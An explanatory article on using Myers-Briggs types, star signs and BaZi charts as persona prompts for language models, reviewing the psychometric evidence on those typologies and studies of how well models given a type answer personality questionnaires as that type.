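# Myers-Briggs types and star signs as personas in language-model prompts

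## What are personality types, star signs and prompt personas?

A personality typology sorts people into a small number of named kinds. The best known is the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire that gives each person one of 16 four-letter codes. Astrology, which assigns a character by date of birth, is far older. People now also use these labels in prompts, telling a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to answer "as an INTJ" or "as a Scorpio". Many psychologists doubt that the schemes describe people well, but the labels can shift a model's answers in regular ways.

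In an invented example, someone asks a model what to do about a friend who wants to borrow money for the third time this year. The request begins "Answer as an ISFJ", and the reply focuses on the friendship, suggests a quiet talk and recommends lending only what the person can afford to lose. The person then repeats the request, changing only "ISFJ" to "ENTP". This time the reply treats the matter as a puzzle, argues both sides and proposes a loan in return for a look at the friend's budget.

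### The Myers-Briggs types

An MBTI code takes one letter from each of four pairs. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the questionnaire, defines the pairs by what a person prefers:

- **Extraversion or introversion (E or I):** drawing energy from the outside world of people and things, or from one's own thoughts and feelings.
- **Sensing or intuition (S or N):** trusting concrete, practical information from the five senses, or trusting connections and possibilities. Intuition gets the N because introversion already has the I.
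- **Thinking or feeling (T or F):** deciding by objective logic, or by one's values and the effect on people.
- **Judging or perceiving (J or P):** living in an ordered way and settling matters, or staying spontaneous and keeping options open.

A Myers-Briggs type has four letters, with two options for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 types. ISFJ and ENTP are opposite types because they share no letters.

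The company compares a preference to handedness. A left-handed person can write right-handed with more effort, and an introvert can be a fine public speaker. The letters do not measure skill, and "judging" does not mean judgmental. According to the Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Myers-Briggs® Overview*, the preferences are inborn, though people can choose to act against them.

The Myers-Briggs scheme began with the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung (1921), whose *Psychological Types* separated extraverts, whose decisions follow outside conditions, from introverts, who interpret the facts through a view of their own. In Jung's example, one man puts on an overcoat because it is cold, while another goes without because he wants to toughen himself. Katharine Cook Briggs, an American who had worked out four temperaments from reading biographies, found that the book's 1923 English translation went well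 beyond her own scheme. During the Second World War she and her daughter, Isabel Briggs Myers, neither of them a psychologist, turned Jung's theory into a questionnaire. They hoped it would help women who were entering industry for the first time to find work that suited them. The first version dates from 1943, and the Educational Testing Service, a large American test publisher, published an updated one in 1962. Jung had discussed three of the four letter pairs in detail. Briggs and Myers added the fourth, judging or perceiving, which was only implicit in his book.

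Jung also described four mental functions, which many MBTI enthusiasts regard as the real content of the types. The Jungian analyst John Beebe summarizes them in *Psychological Types*, an essay that shares its title with Jung's book: through sensation people register that something is there, through thinking they name it, through feeling they judge its worth, and through intuition they sense where it is heading. Each function can turn outward or inward, which makes eight. For instance, extraverted thinking relies on outside standards, such as facts or accepted ideas, while introverted thinking starts from the thinker's own ideas and returns to them. In MBTI theory, the last letter of the code shows which function a person turns outward: thinking or feeling for a J, sensing or intuition for a P. That function comes first in extraverts but second in introverts, whose leading function turns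 inward. An ENTP therefore leads with extraverted intuition and an ISFJ with introverted sensing.

### The MBTI and the 16Personalities website

The official MBTI is copyrighted and not free. People take it through a certified practitioner or on the publisher's website. Far more people have come across the four-letter types on 16Personalities, a website with a free test. By the site's own count, people have taken that test more than 1.5 billion times, while a common estimate is that 50 million people have taken the MBTI.

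16Personalities says its test is not the MBTI. It kept the four-letter code because the code was familiar, but it dropped Jung's functions and built its scales by reworking the Big Five, the trait model most used in personality research. It reports each scale as a percentage and adds a fifth scale for self-confidence and sensitivity to stress, so a full result reads, for example, INTJ-A ("assertive") or INTJ-T ("turbulent").

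The meanings of the letters also differ. In 16Personalities' *Our Framework*, the S stands for "Observant" people and the P for "Prospecting" ones. It says introverts tend to be sensitive to sound, sight and smell, and thinking types tend to hide their feelings and value efficiency over cooperation. The MBTI publisher's definitions of those letters include none of this. The website warns that five people who all call themselves INFJ may mean different things by it.

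AI researchers often don't distinguish the official MBTI from unofficial tests. Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025), in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, call the 16Personalities test "official" and use it to check whether a model answers as the MBTI type they assigned. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) uses a 60-item "standardized MBTI questionnaire" taken from earlier work on language models. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research on psychological tests, uses the looser name "MBTI-style" for tests inspired by Jung's theory, which suits the unofficial ones better. Prompts can be ambiguous in the same way, because the four letters of a type don't show which definition the writer meant.

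### Traits, motives and birth dates

Academic psychologists mostly prefer traits to types. The Big Five model scores a person on five scales: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (consideration and trust) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). According to the Myers-Briggs Company, people differ in kind in type theory, while in trait theory everyone has some amount of each quality. The choice matters most for people near the middle. Two people who score 51% and 49% towards extraversion are almost alike, but a type system gives them opposite letters, and it gives the person at 51% the same letter as someone at 95%.

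The Enneagram sorts people into nine types by their core motivations and fears. Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka (2024) used Google result counts as a rough gauge of popularity in *How accurate are popular personality test frameworks at predicting life outcomes*. They found more than 30 million results for the MBTI, more than 11 million for the Enneagram and more than 4 million for the Big Five, the model that researchers favour.

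Western astrology assigns a person a sun sign by date of birth rather than by questionnaire. Astrologers divide the zodiac, the band of sky through which the sun appears to travel in a year, into twelve equal parts, and a person's sun sign is the part the sun was in when they were born. The sun spends about a month in each. People born between late September and late October are Libras, and those born in the following month are Scorpios. Each sign has a traditional character. Libras are supposed to be fair-minded and fond of harmony, and Scorpios intense and secretive. A full birth chart also uses the moon, the planets, and the hour and place of birth, but "as a Scorpio" normally refers only to the sun sign.

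BaZi, a Chinese system also known as the Four Pillars of Destiny, uses the birth date and hour too. The year, month, day and hour each get a "pillar" of two symbols, one of ten heavenly stems and one of twelve earthly branches. The eight symbols give the system its name, which means "eight characters". Each symbol has one of five elements (wood, fire, earth, metal or water) in a yin or yang form. A prompt in *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* (2026) contains the worked chart 己未, 丙午, 辛亥, 甲子, whose stems are yin earth, yang fire, yin metal and yang wood. Practitioners use the day's stem, here yin metal, to represent the person, and interpret the other symbols by their relation to it. Stems and branches advance together in a cycle of 60. The year's stem determines each month's stem, and the day's stem determines each hour's, so there are 60 × 12 × 60 × 12 = 518,400 possible charts,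 compared with twelve sun signs.

### Language models, persona prompts and chance

A language model calculates how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. Developers set the model's parameters, the numbers used in that calculation, by training it on enormous amounts of text and then training it further to hold a conversation. The model writes an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before calculating the next.

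A prompt is the text a model receives. In most chat products, the developer places a system prompt containing standing instructions before the user's first message, and the user usually does not see it. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a particular sort of character, and it can go in the system prompt or in an ordinary message. It does not change the model's parameters, so removing the prompt removes its effect. Researchers measure that effect by comparing the answers with a baseline, which is the same model's answers on the same task without a persona prompt.

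Some persona prompts are little more than a label. The shortest version that Besta and colleagues tried is "Respond from an ISFP perspective." Others describe the character in detail. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks* (2026), a simulation of a social network, has a system prompt for "Alex_0", a 34-year-old nurse. The prompt limits posts to 60 words, bans any mention of being an AI, and sets Alex's Big Five traits in five lines. Openness is high, which the prompt explains as being curious, imaginative and quick to explore new ideas; agreeableness is low, and the other three are average. The difference matters for any experiment on personas because a description tells the model which traits to display, while a bare "ISFP" leaves it with only the associations those letters had in its training text.

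The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. Once the model has calculated its probabilities, the software usually picks the next token by a weighted random draw, a step known as sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the chance of picking that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

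where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Suppose three candidates have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the chances become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. Close to zero, the likeliest token wins almost every time. One different token early on changes the text on which all later tokens depend, so two answers can drift a long way apart.

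In the experiment with the friend's loan, the two replies might have differed even if both requests had begun "Answer as an ISFJ", so a fair comparison needs repeated runs of each prompt. When Besta and colleagues gave their models the personality test, they collected five answers to every item at a temperature of 1.

### Who writes type labels into prompts

Hobbyists use these personas for fun and for fiction. Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new software, advertises *OpenPDB*, a tool that generates AI characters from MBTI types, Enneagram types and "instincts". It runs on the user's own computer and is promoted for creative projects, role-play and business strategy.

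Some companion products also use astrology. A project entry at Manus, an AI agent company, describes a chat product with 24 characters based on 12 zodiac personalities. It offers emotional support and lets users rehearse conversations with a partner. The characters also keep memories and adjust to the user's mood, so their replies depend on more than the star sign.

BaZi has attracted developers of virtual characters for games and stories. In *BaZi-Based Character Simulation Benchmark*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), at the company MirrorAI and several universities, describe a program that converts a birth date and hour, a gender and a place of birth into the eight symbols. Later steps interpret the symbols as personality traits and as tendencies in health, career, wealth, relationships and family. The result becomes a persona prompt that can change with the date. The researchers present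 BaZi as a cultural vocabulary for describing characters, like astrology or the MBTI, and make no metaphysical claims for it.

Researchers mostly want personas to add variety. When they simulate a crowd with one model, its members need to behave differently, and varying their age or occupation may not be enough. *CollabSim* (2026), a method for studying how AI agents work together, gives each agent a gender, age group, education and occupation. It also adds a Big Five profile, on the grounds that demographic details explain only a limited part of the variation in behaviour. Each trait is either high or low, which gives 2⁵ = 32 profiles and in effect turns a trait model into a set of types.

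In other studies the type label is mainly a convenience for the reader. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) released thirteen agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network for AI agents, and gave four of them distinct personality files. They matched the four to MBTI types "for accessibility" and used the Big Five for analysis. Over a week, "Oracle", the INTJ, averaged 9 words per post or comment, and "Explainer", the ENFJ, averaged 261. But each file specified values, limits, tone and posting habits at length, and Oracle's instructions were to speak rarely and with certainty. The gap is therefore good evidence that a detailed persona prompt changes behaviour, but almost no evidence of what effect the label INTJ would have by itself.

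## Do personality types and star signs describe people accurately?

Myers-Briggs types describe people roughly, but star signs do not describe them at all. The four MBTI scales measure real differences between people, but reducing each scale to a letter loses much of that information. If the types are real kinds of people, scores on each scale should fall into two groups, and people should get the same type when they retake the test. The scales should also agree with better-established measures of personality, and the types should predict something about how people live.

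### Most people score near the middle

If everyone is by nature either an introvert or an extravert, scores on the E–I scale should form two humps with a dip between them. Isabel Briggs Myers thought which side of the dividing line a person fell on mattered more than how far from it they were, which makes most sense if few people score near the line. Most studies have found a single hump peaking near the middle, much like the distribution of women's heights.

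McCrae and Costa (1989), in *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model*, compared the MBTI results of 468 people aged 19 to 93 with Big Five scores from both the participants and people who knew them. They found no support for either/or preferences or for distinct types. In their view, either Jung's theory is wrong or the MBTI fails to capture it. Ferretti and colleagues later found roughly bell-shaped scores on their own MBTI-style test. On a bell curve, the line between two types runs through the most crowded part, with about 38% of people scoring within half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) of the average.

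The Myers-Briggs Company replies, in a white paper by Patrick Kerwin, that the MBTI, like a pregnancy test, sorts people and does not measure them. Kerwin also returns to the comparison with handedness, arguing that most people use both hands every day, yet nobody concludes that left- and right-handedness are unreal. But when people report which hand they use for a list of tasks, their answers form a large right-handed group and a small left-handed one, with few people in between, a pattern that the MBTI lacks.

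A single hump in MBTI scores doesn't quite disprove the existence of types. Bess and Harvey (2002) looked for two humps and did not find them, but concluded only that supporters of types had lost a potentially powerful piece of evidence. Two overlapping groups can produce a single hump if their averages are close enough. For two equally large, bell-shaped groups with the same spread, this happens when the averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. At two standard deviations, a cutoff halfway between the averages would misclassify 16% of people. With four such scales and independent errors, only about half of people (0.84⁴) would get a fully correct type. So even if the types exist, a questionnaire with scores like these would often assign the wrong one.

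### How often the letters change on a retest

*The Utility of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* (Pittenger, 1993) reviewed the research and found too little evidence for the claims of the test's supporters. In another article that year, Pittenger reported a statistic that critics often cite, that as many as half of the people who retake the test after five weeks get a different type. Kerwin objects that the figure comes from a 1979 study, which must have used Form G, the version then on sale, or an older one. On Form M, which replaced Form G in 1998, 65% of people kept all four letters after four weeks and 93% kept at least three. But The Myers-Briggs Company's figures for its newest version, released in 2018, are closer to the old ones, with just over half of people keeping all four letters and 90% keeping at least three.

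Half sounds bad, but it is what fairly stable letters produce. On Form G, each letter stayed the same for about 83% of people who took the test again within nine months. A type stays the same only if all four letters do. If the letters vary independently, the chance of that is

0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47

which is close to the reported figure of about 50%. After more than nine months, about 75% of people kept a given letter. That gives 0.75⁴, or about 32%, against a reported 36%. Both reported figures are a little higher than the calculation. Rounding may explain some of the gap, and changes probably also cluster in the same people, such as those who score near the middle on several scales. The sum works backwards too: for 65% of people to keep their whole type on Form M, each letter must repeat about 90% of the time.

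The company prefers to compare its figure with chance. A test that assigned types at random would repeat a person's type one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time, so a rate of about 50% is eight times better. But this comparison shows only that the results aren't random. Someone who has just learned that she is an INFJ would more likely want to know her chance of getting the same result next month, which is between a half and two-thirds according to the publisher's own figures.

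### Good scales can still give unstable types

Defenders of the MBTI often answer the complaint about retests by citing its internal consistency, which is how well the questions on one scale agree with each other. Psychologists usually report this as Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, and by convention anything above .70 is acceptable. The MBTI scales score around .90. *MBTI® Form M Manual Supplement* (Schaubhut, Herk and Thompson, 2009) reports values between .80 and .92 across nine ethnic groups, so the result does not depend on one kind of respondent.

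Independent reviews have mostly found the Myers–Briggs scales reliable. Capraro and Capraro (2002) pooled earlier studies and found generally strong reliability, both within scales and over time. The thinking–feeling scale varied most, from .64 to .87. They also found that only 14 of 210 studies had calculated reliability from their own data, and more than half did not mention it. *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* (Erford, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 193 studies of Form M with 57,170 participants. Internal consistency ranged from .845 to .921, and the scales agreed well with similar scales on six other personality tests. But only ten articles supplied figures on consistency, while 178 reported how common each type was. The review is good evidence that the questions on each scale belong together, but it included no studies that tested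 whether the questions group into four scales or whether people get the same type when they retake the test.

Even a consistent scale has some error in it. If s is the standard deviation of the scores, the typical error in one person's score is

s × √(1 − alpha) = s × √0.10 ≈ 0.32s

On a bell curve, about a quarter of people score within that distance of the middle, so ordinary error could easily give them the other letter. This can happen even if the questions are sound, because the scoring puts the cutoff where many people score.

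The retest figures support this explanation. Suppose scores form a bell curve on both occasions, the line runs through the middle, and r is the correlation between the first and second scores (1 means that everyone keeps exactly the same position, 0 that the two are unrelated). The chance that a person keeps a letter is then

½ + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. For Form M, Schaubhut and colleagues list correlations between .94 and .97 over four weeks, which is excellent. Put into the formula and multiplied together, the four correlations imply that 66% of people should keep their whole type. The reported figure is 65%. In a different sample of 409 people, who took the test again after anything from a few days to more than four years, the correlations were only .67 to .73. By the same calculation, fewer than a third of that group would have kept all four letters.

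The company fairly complains that nobody holds the Big Five to the same standard. When people retake a widely used Big Five questionnaire after three months, their two sets of scores have correlations of .75 to .83. If its users split each trait into "high" and "low", as *CollabSim* does when it gives characters to AI agents, only about 31% of people would keep the same five-part profile. Researchers normally avoid this problem by leaving the scores as numbers, so a small change in a score doesn't move someone into a different category.

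### What the scales measure

McCrae and Costa saw some merit in the MBTI. They found that its four scales measure aspects of four of the Big Five traits, and later studies have repeated the result. The MBTI's publisher cites an analysis by Arneson (2016), which pooled seven samples totaling 2,243 people. The correlations below are the strongest for each scale, adjusted upward to allow for measurement error.

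| MBTI scale | Closest Big Five trait | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–introversion | Extraversion (higher for E) | .79 |
| Sensing–intuition | Openness (higher for N) | .65 |
| Judging–perceiving | Conscientiousness (higher for J) | .53 |
| Thinking–feeling | Agreeableness (higher for F) | .42 |

The first scale measures nearly the same thing as extraversion, while the last correlates much more weakly with agreeableness. No scale measures neuroticism. Introverts score somewhat higher on it (a correlation of .27), but a calm person and an anxious one can easily get the same code.

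A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences was harsher in 1991. It concluded that only the extraversion scale had shown strong validity, meaning high correlations with tests of the same trait and low correlations with tests of other traits. The evidence for the sensing–intuition and thinking–feeling scales was weaker. The committee found too little well-designed research to justify using the MBTI in career counselling, and called its popularity without proven scientific worth "troublesome".

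The Myers-Briggs Company argues that anyone who denies the MBTI all validity must say the same of the Big Five, because the two overlap so much. This is a good reply to people who call the test meaningless, but it only defends the scales. McCrae and Costa had already accepted that the scales measure something, and they proposed interpreting MBTI results through the Big Five instead of Jung's theory.

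The Jungian functions have even less support. James Reynierse (2009) reviewed the theory of how leading and supporting functions combine and concluded that it does not fit the facts. The full order of functions that the theory assumes appeared in only one of 540 test results. The evidence that ENTPs tend to be sociable and curious is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they "lead with extraverted intuition".

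### How much the types predict

Ferretti and colleagues directly compared the popular systems. They asked 559 paid participants in the United States about 37 outcomes, including life satisfaction, close friendships, income, exercise and criminal convictions. They could not use the official MBTI, so they wrote their own MBTI-style test with 60 questions, the same number as in their Big Five test. They then tried to predict each outcome from each set of results.

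A model with more inputs can look better just because it fits chance patterns in one sample. To prevent this, the researchers divided the participants into ten parts, fitted each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. They measured accuracy with R, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone.

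| Information used | Average R over the outcomes |
|---|---|
| Big Five scores | 0.23 |
| Big Five scores without neuroticism | 0.18 |
| MBTI-style scores on four scales | 0.15 |
| Four MBTI-style letters | 0.11 |
| Sun sign | 0 |

On this measure, the Big Five did about twice as well as the four letters. Much of the gap arises because reducing scores to letters loses information and because the MBTI-style test has no neuroticism scale. With both differences removed, the Big Five scored 0.18 and the MBTI-style test 0.15, a difference the researchers say could be due to chance. Adding the MBTI-style results to the Big Five did not improve the predictions. Enneagram types did slightly better than the four letters.

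All these predictions are weak. The Big Five account for about 5% of the differences between people in these outcomes and the Myers-Briggs letters for about 1%, taking the square of R as a rough measure. The choice of outcomes probably also helped the Big Five, because several concern satisfaction or distress, and neuroticism scales already include questions about worry and low mood.

Ferretti and colleagues published a letter of reply from the Myers-Briggs Company with their study. The letter's most important objection is that they never tested the official MBTI. They had acknowledged this and offered to compare their test with the official one if the company provided it free. As a partial check, they compared their results with the types that 118 participants remembered from an earlier test, and found that 72% of single letters and 32% of whole types matched. Bad memories and bad earlier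 tests would both lower those figures, but the official MBTI could still do somewhat better or worse than their test. Even so, the loss from turning scores into letters should affect any test with bell-shaped scores, and the official MBTI has no neuroticism scale either.

The company also objected to an article in which the researchers placed MBTI-style tests halfway between astrology and science. It pointed out that the letters, unlike sun signs, had some predictive power, which is a difference in kind. It also has a point about the arithmetic, but the correction does not help its case, because the letters explain about a quarter as much of the differences as the Big Five, not half.

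The letter did not mention one gap in the study. The researchers entered the four letters of each type as separate predictors, so the analysis could not detect effects that depend on how the letters combine. Type theory holds that these combinations matter, and that intuition, for instance, works differently in an INTJ and an ENFP.

The letter's broader defence is that the MBTI was never meant to predict how people's lives go. Moyle and Hackston (2018), who both have ties to the publisher, argue that a test for personal development needs different evidence from a test for hiring, and should be judged by whether people find it accurate and useful. In one survey by the publisher, 82% of people who remembered taking the MBTI called it at least moderately useful. The company does advise against using it to choose job candidates. But the same letter also cites studies that link types to teaching,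 innovation and even dreams, so the company does not really treat prediction as irrelevant.

Some of those studies are good evidence that the types carry information. Anderson, Kulas and Thompson (2018) asked 160 students to rate imaginary managers of the 16 types, then compared the answers with colleagues' ratings of 4,450 real managers whose types were known. The two sets of ratings agreed when the types matched and diverged when the types were opposite. The colleagues were rating someone else, so self-report alone can't explain the result. However, the study compared averages for each type, and an average over hundreds of managers can closely match the stereotype even if type is a very poor guide to any one of them.

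Other studies in the company's favour are smaller. Harrington and Loffredo (2010) found that among 166 mostly female students, introverts tended to prefer online classes and extraverts face-to-face ones. Biderman and colleagues (2012) found that the judging scale predicted academic performance better than a Big Five measure of conscientiousness. Neither result is surprising if the MBTI scales are rough trait measures. There is also some reason for caution about the literature as a whole, because Coffield and colleagues (2004) estimated that between a third and a half of published work on the MBTI came from conferences or a journal run by its supporters.

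### Star signs

A sun sign has perfect retest reliability because a date of birth never changes, but this doesn't help if the sign is unrelated to character. Ferretti and colleagues found that sun signs had no predictive value for the 37 outcomes, even when they used a second statistical method in case the first had fitted noise.

A sample of 559 could still miss a very small effect. In 2025 Bill Chopik, a psychologist at Michigan State University, compared the Big Five scores of 324,929 people by star sign and posted the results on the social network Bluesky. Sign explained less than 0.1% of the variation in personality. An equivalent effect on height would put the average member of each sign about two millimetres above or below the general average. With some 27,000 people per sign, even a small difference would have shown up clearly. Chopik published charts and a short description rather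 than a full paper, but his finding agrees with that of Ferretti and colleagues.

*A Double-blind Test of Astrology*, published in *Nature* in 1985 by the physicist Shawn Carlson, tested full birth charts, which addresses astrologers' frequent objection that the sun sign is only a fragment of the chart. Carlson gave 28 astrologers a total of more than 100 charts, each with three personality profiles from a standard questionnaire. One of the three belonged to the person born at that time, and neither the astrologers nor the people who dealt with them knew which. The astrologers expected to pick the right profile at least half the time, but they picked it about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

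Carlson also asked volunteers to choose their own chart reading from a set of three, and they too did no better than chance. But the volunteers were equally bad at recognising their own questionnaire profiles, so this half of the experiment is better evidence that people judge descriptions of themselves poorly than that astrology doesn't work.

### Why a wrong description can feel right

The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated that weakness in an experiment he published in 1949. He gave 39 of his students a personality test and, a week later, handed them all the same report, presented as if it were individual. He had taken most of its 13 statements from an astrology book. The students rated how well the report described them on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. One statement told them that they were sometimes extroverted and sociable and sometimes introverted and reserved,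 which covers both letters of the first MBTI pair.

People tend to accept a vague and mostly flattering description of themselves as accurate, especially if they think someone wrote it for them. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the American showman P. T. Barnum. It explains how horoscopes can satisfy readers without containing any information about them. It also weakens the argument that satisfied customers show a description is accurate, since Forer's students were satisfied too.

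Critics often say that MBTI descriptions work the same way, but the publisher has evidence against the strong version of that claim. In a study by its researcher Nancy Schaubhut (2013), 1,886 people who had taken the MBTI rated several type descriptions, including their own and its exact opposite. On average, people of all 16 types rated their own type's description highest, even against one that differed by a single letter. The difference was large for five types, medium for nine and small for INTJ and INFJ. The Myers-Briggs Company's *Reliability and validity of the MBTI® instrument* cites an older study by Carskadon and Cook (1982), in which people unfamiliar with the theory also favoured their own descriptions, most of them eight weeks after the test.

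MBTI descriptions are more specific than Forer's report, but people recognise themselves in them because the descriptions summarise their own answers. A person who answers on the questionnaire that she enjoys parties and dislikes schedules is described as sociable and spontaneous. A horoscope isn't based on such answers, so it has to rely on statements that suit nearly everyone.

Flattery affects how accurate a description seems, even when the description contains information. Ferretti and colleagues gave 236 people reports based on the different systems, in random order. 10% disagreed that the MBTI-style report made them feel good about their personality, compared with 19% for the Big Five report. "Thinking" is a kinder term than "low agreeableness". Another 241 people rated both reports between "somewhat" and "quite" accurate on average, with the MBTI-style report very slightly ahead, although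 the Big Five had predicted twice as well.

The same habit extends to predictions from AI. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, had 238 people fill in astrology and personality questionnaires and play a simulated investment game. They then read made-up predictions about their future as investors, attributed to an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. People who believed the astrological or personality-based predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, and those with a more analytical style of thinking were not noticeably more sceptical. The half who received favourable predictions rated them as more valid, reliable, useful and personal than the half who received unfavourable ones rated theirs.

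## Does a model told its type answer the personality test as that type?

A model told its type usually answers the test as that type, provided it is good at following instructions. Some recent models given only a four-letter label answer most of the questionnaire as that type should, whereas many open models from 2023 and early 2024 ignored even a detailed description. But passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the questions only require the model to repeat information from the prompt. Models with no assigned type most often come out as ENFJ, which may be partly due to the wording of the test.

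### Three ways to write a type into a prompt

Besta and colleagues call their method MBTI-in-Thoughts. It works entirely through the prompt, and they tried three styles of prompt for the 16 types.

The shortest is the bare tag, "Respond from an ISFP perspective."

The second prompt style names the type and adds some MBTI theory, which the researchers obtained by having a language model summarise the standard MBTI literature. However, the sample in their appendix includes no theory. It begins "Answer as if you had an INTJ personality type" and asks for an answer that reflects the type's strengths and weaknesses.

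The third style describes how a person of the type behaves without naming the type. The ESTJ profile opens "You are characterized by your practical, realistic, and matter-of-fact approach" and has seven paragraphs on topics such as communication, leadership, relationships and stress. The researchers left out the name so that the model would draw on its general knowledge of people, not only on texts about psychology. But the ISFP profile includes the type's nicknames, "Adventurer or Artist", and describes the character as "introverted, sensing, feeling, and perceptive", which is the code written out.

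A bare tag works only if the model already associates the type's letters with a character. A behavioural profile could work just as well for a personality nobody has named, so its success isn't evidence that the MBTI type matters.

### How MBTI-in-Thoughts checks the type

The check runs as follows:

1. The prompt assigns a type to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.
2. Four worked examples follow, one for each letter pair. Each consists of a statement and an answer that suits the assigned type.
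3. The model receives one of the 60 statements in the 16Personalities test. It writes a short justification and then picks one of seven ratings, from "Agree" to "Disagree".
4. The researchers collect five answers to each statement at a temperature of 1.
5. A program submits the ratings to the 16Personalities website, which returns a score from 0 to 100 for each letter pair.

The models' scores clearly matched their assigned types on three of the four pairs: extraversion and introversion, thinking and feeling, and judging and perceiving. Scores for sensing and intuition separated less well for some types. Besta and colleagues suggest this is because the pair concerns how people gather information, which shows less in a short written answer than sociability or emotion does.

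The test itself may be part of the problem. The MBTI defines sensing and intuition by the kind of information people trust, but the version of the 16Personalities test printed in *When Personality Meets Quantization* measures them partly with questions about art museums, life after death and whether the person is artistic. A model that can state the MBTI definition correctly could still fail to answer these questions as a sensing type would.

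Besta and colleagues only partly compared the prompt styles. Their main result comes from prompts that named the type. When they repeated the test with the unnamed profiles, the pairs still separated, though less cleanly. They did not report results for the bare tag separately, so their check can't show how much of the effect comes from the label alone.

### What the label does by itself

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents*, come closer to isolating the label. As a baseline for the more elaborate method they were developing, they used a simple prompt that gave the model a name, a gender, an age and one sentence of the form "Your MBTI personality type is INTP." They tested all 16 types on GPT-4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, using two questionnaires of 93 and 70 two-choice questions. They ran every combination five times and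 calculated how many answers matched each letter of the assigned type.

The label produced all four correct letters in 82 of 96 cases (three models, two questionnaires and 16 types). A letter counts as correct here if more than half of the relevant answers match it, and there was one exact tie. This is strong evidence that these models can interpret and apply the codes without help.

The 13 failures are at least as interesting, because they all involved sensing and intuition or judging and perceiving, and the same types kept causing trouble. A model told that it was an ISFP leaned towards intuition in five of six cases, when it should have leaned towards sensing. ENTJ passed on one questionnaire and failed on the other with all three models:

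| Model told it is an ENTJ | Intuitive answers, 93 questions | Intuitive answers, 70 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 48% |

The prompt and the models were the same, so the difference must come from the questions. A researcher who used only the second questionnaire would have concluded that all three models had become ESTJs.

The models may be answering from the popular image of a type rather than the definitions of its four letters. ISFPs have a reputation as artists, which suggests imagination, and ENTJs as commanders, which suggests practicality. Both images suggest the wrong second letter. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain why the errors clustered in a few types while the other letters caused little difficulty.

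### Earlier models often ignored the type

In 2023, telling a model its personality often made almost no difference to its test answers. In *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, Pan and Zeng (2023) used a 93-question test with two possible answers, A and B, and took the letter to which the model assigned the higher probability. They told Bloom, an open model, that it was outgoing, inventive and spontaneous. Only one answer moved on the sensing–intuition scale and two on judging–perceiving, which was enough to change its type from ISTJ to INTP. Its extraversion score did not change. They told Baichuan, another open model, that it was very introverted, practical and fond of planning, but it remained an ENFP.

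Pan and Zeng also tried a less direct prompt, with three example questions already answered in the desired style, and it had little effect on either model. But a character description changed ChatGPT's type from ENTJ to INFP and raised its introverted answers from 9 to 20 out of 21. They concluded that a persona prompt works only if a model has had enough instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. Without that training, a model mainly continues text, and a description of an outgoing person is only part of the text before the question.

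Instruction tuning wasn't always enough, however. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, tested 12 open models available in early 2024, nearly all tuned for chat or instructions. Their prompts gave the type along with its strengths, weaknesses, typical careers, relationships and behaviour under stress. They ran the 16Personalities test on each model 30 times for each type at each of two temperatures, 11,520 tests in all, and counted how often the result matched all four letters of the assigned type.

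At the lower temperature, four models matched the assigned type more than half of the time: SOLAR (79%), Dolphin (65%), NeuralChat (58%) and Llama 3 8B (52%). Phi-3 was next at 30%. Mistral, Mixtral, Vicuna and the smaller Llama 2 each scored about 6%, or one in 16, which is what a model would get by testing as the same type whatever type it was assigned. Mistral and Vicuna did this, with Mistral always testing as ESFJ and Vicuna as ENFJ.

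Even the better models were inconsistent across types. SOLAR matched 12 of the 16 types every time, but for most of the other four it repeatedly gave the same wrong type. Its 79% average therefore comes mostly from the 12 types it always matched.

A model's later training evidently matters a good deal here, since Dolphin and NeuralChat are both built on Mistral yet followed the prompt about ten times as often as Mistral did. Size does not explain the differences, because Mixtral was the largest of the 12 models and among the worst. Ignorance of the MBTI is not a good explanation either. La Cava and Tagarelli first asked the models to describe the types and found their descriptions moderately close in meaning to those of experts.

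Adding a suitable occupation to the prompt sometimes helped, mainly with the models that were already good at the task. Nine of the 12 answered almost perfectly as ENFJs when the prompt also gave them a job that psychologists had matched to that type. Most of the models tested as ENFJ to begin with, which makes this result less impressive.

These studies didn't test any of the strongest models of late 2026, so the failures they found are weak evidence of what current models can do. The failures do show that knowing what a type is and answering as that type are separate abilities.

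### The questions often repeat the prompt

When researchers give a questionnaire to a model with a persona prompt, they already know the intended answers because they wrote most of them into the prompt, whereas a psychologist can learn something new about a person from a questionnaire.

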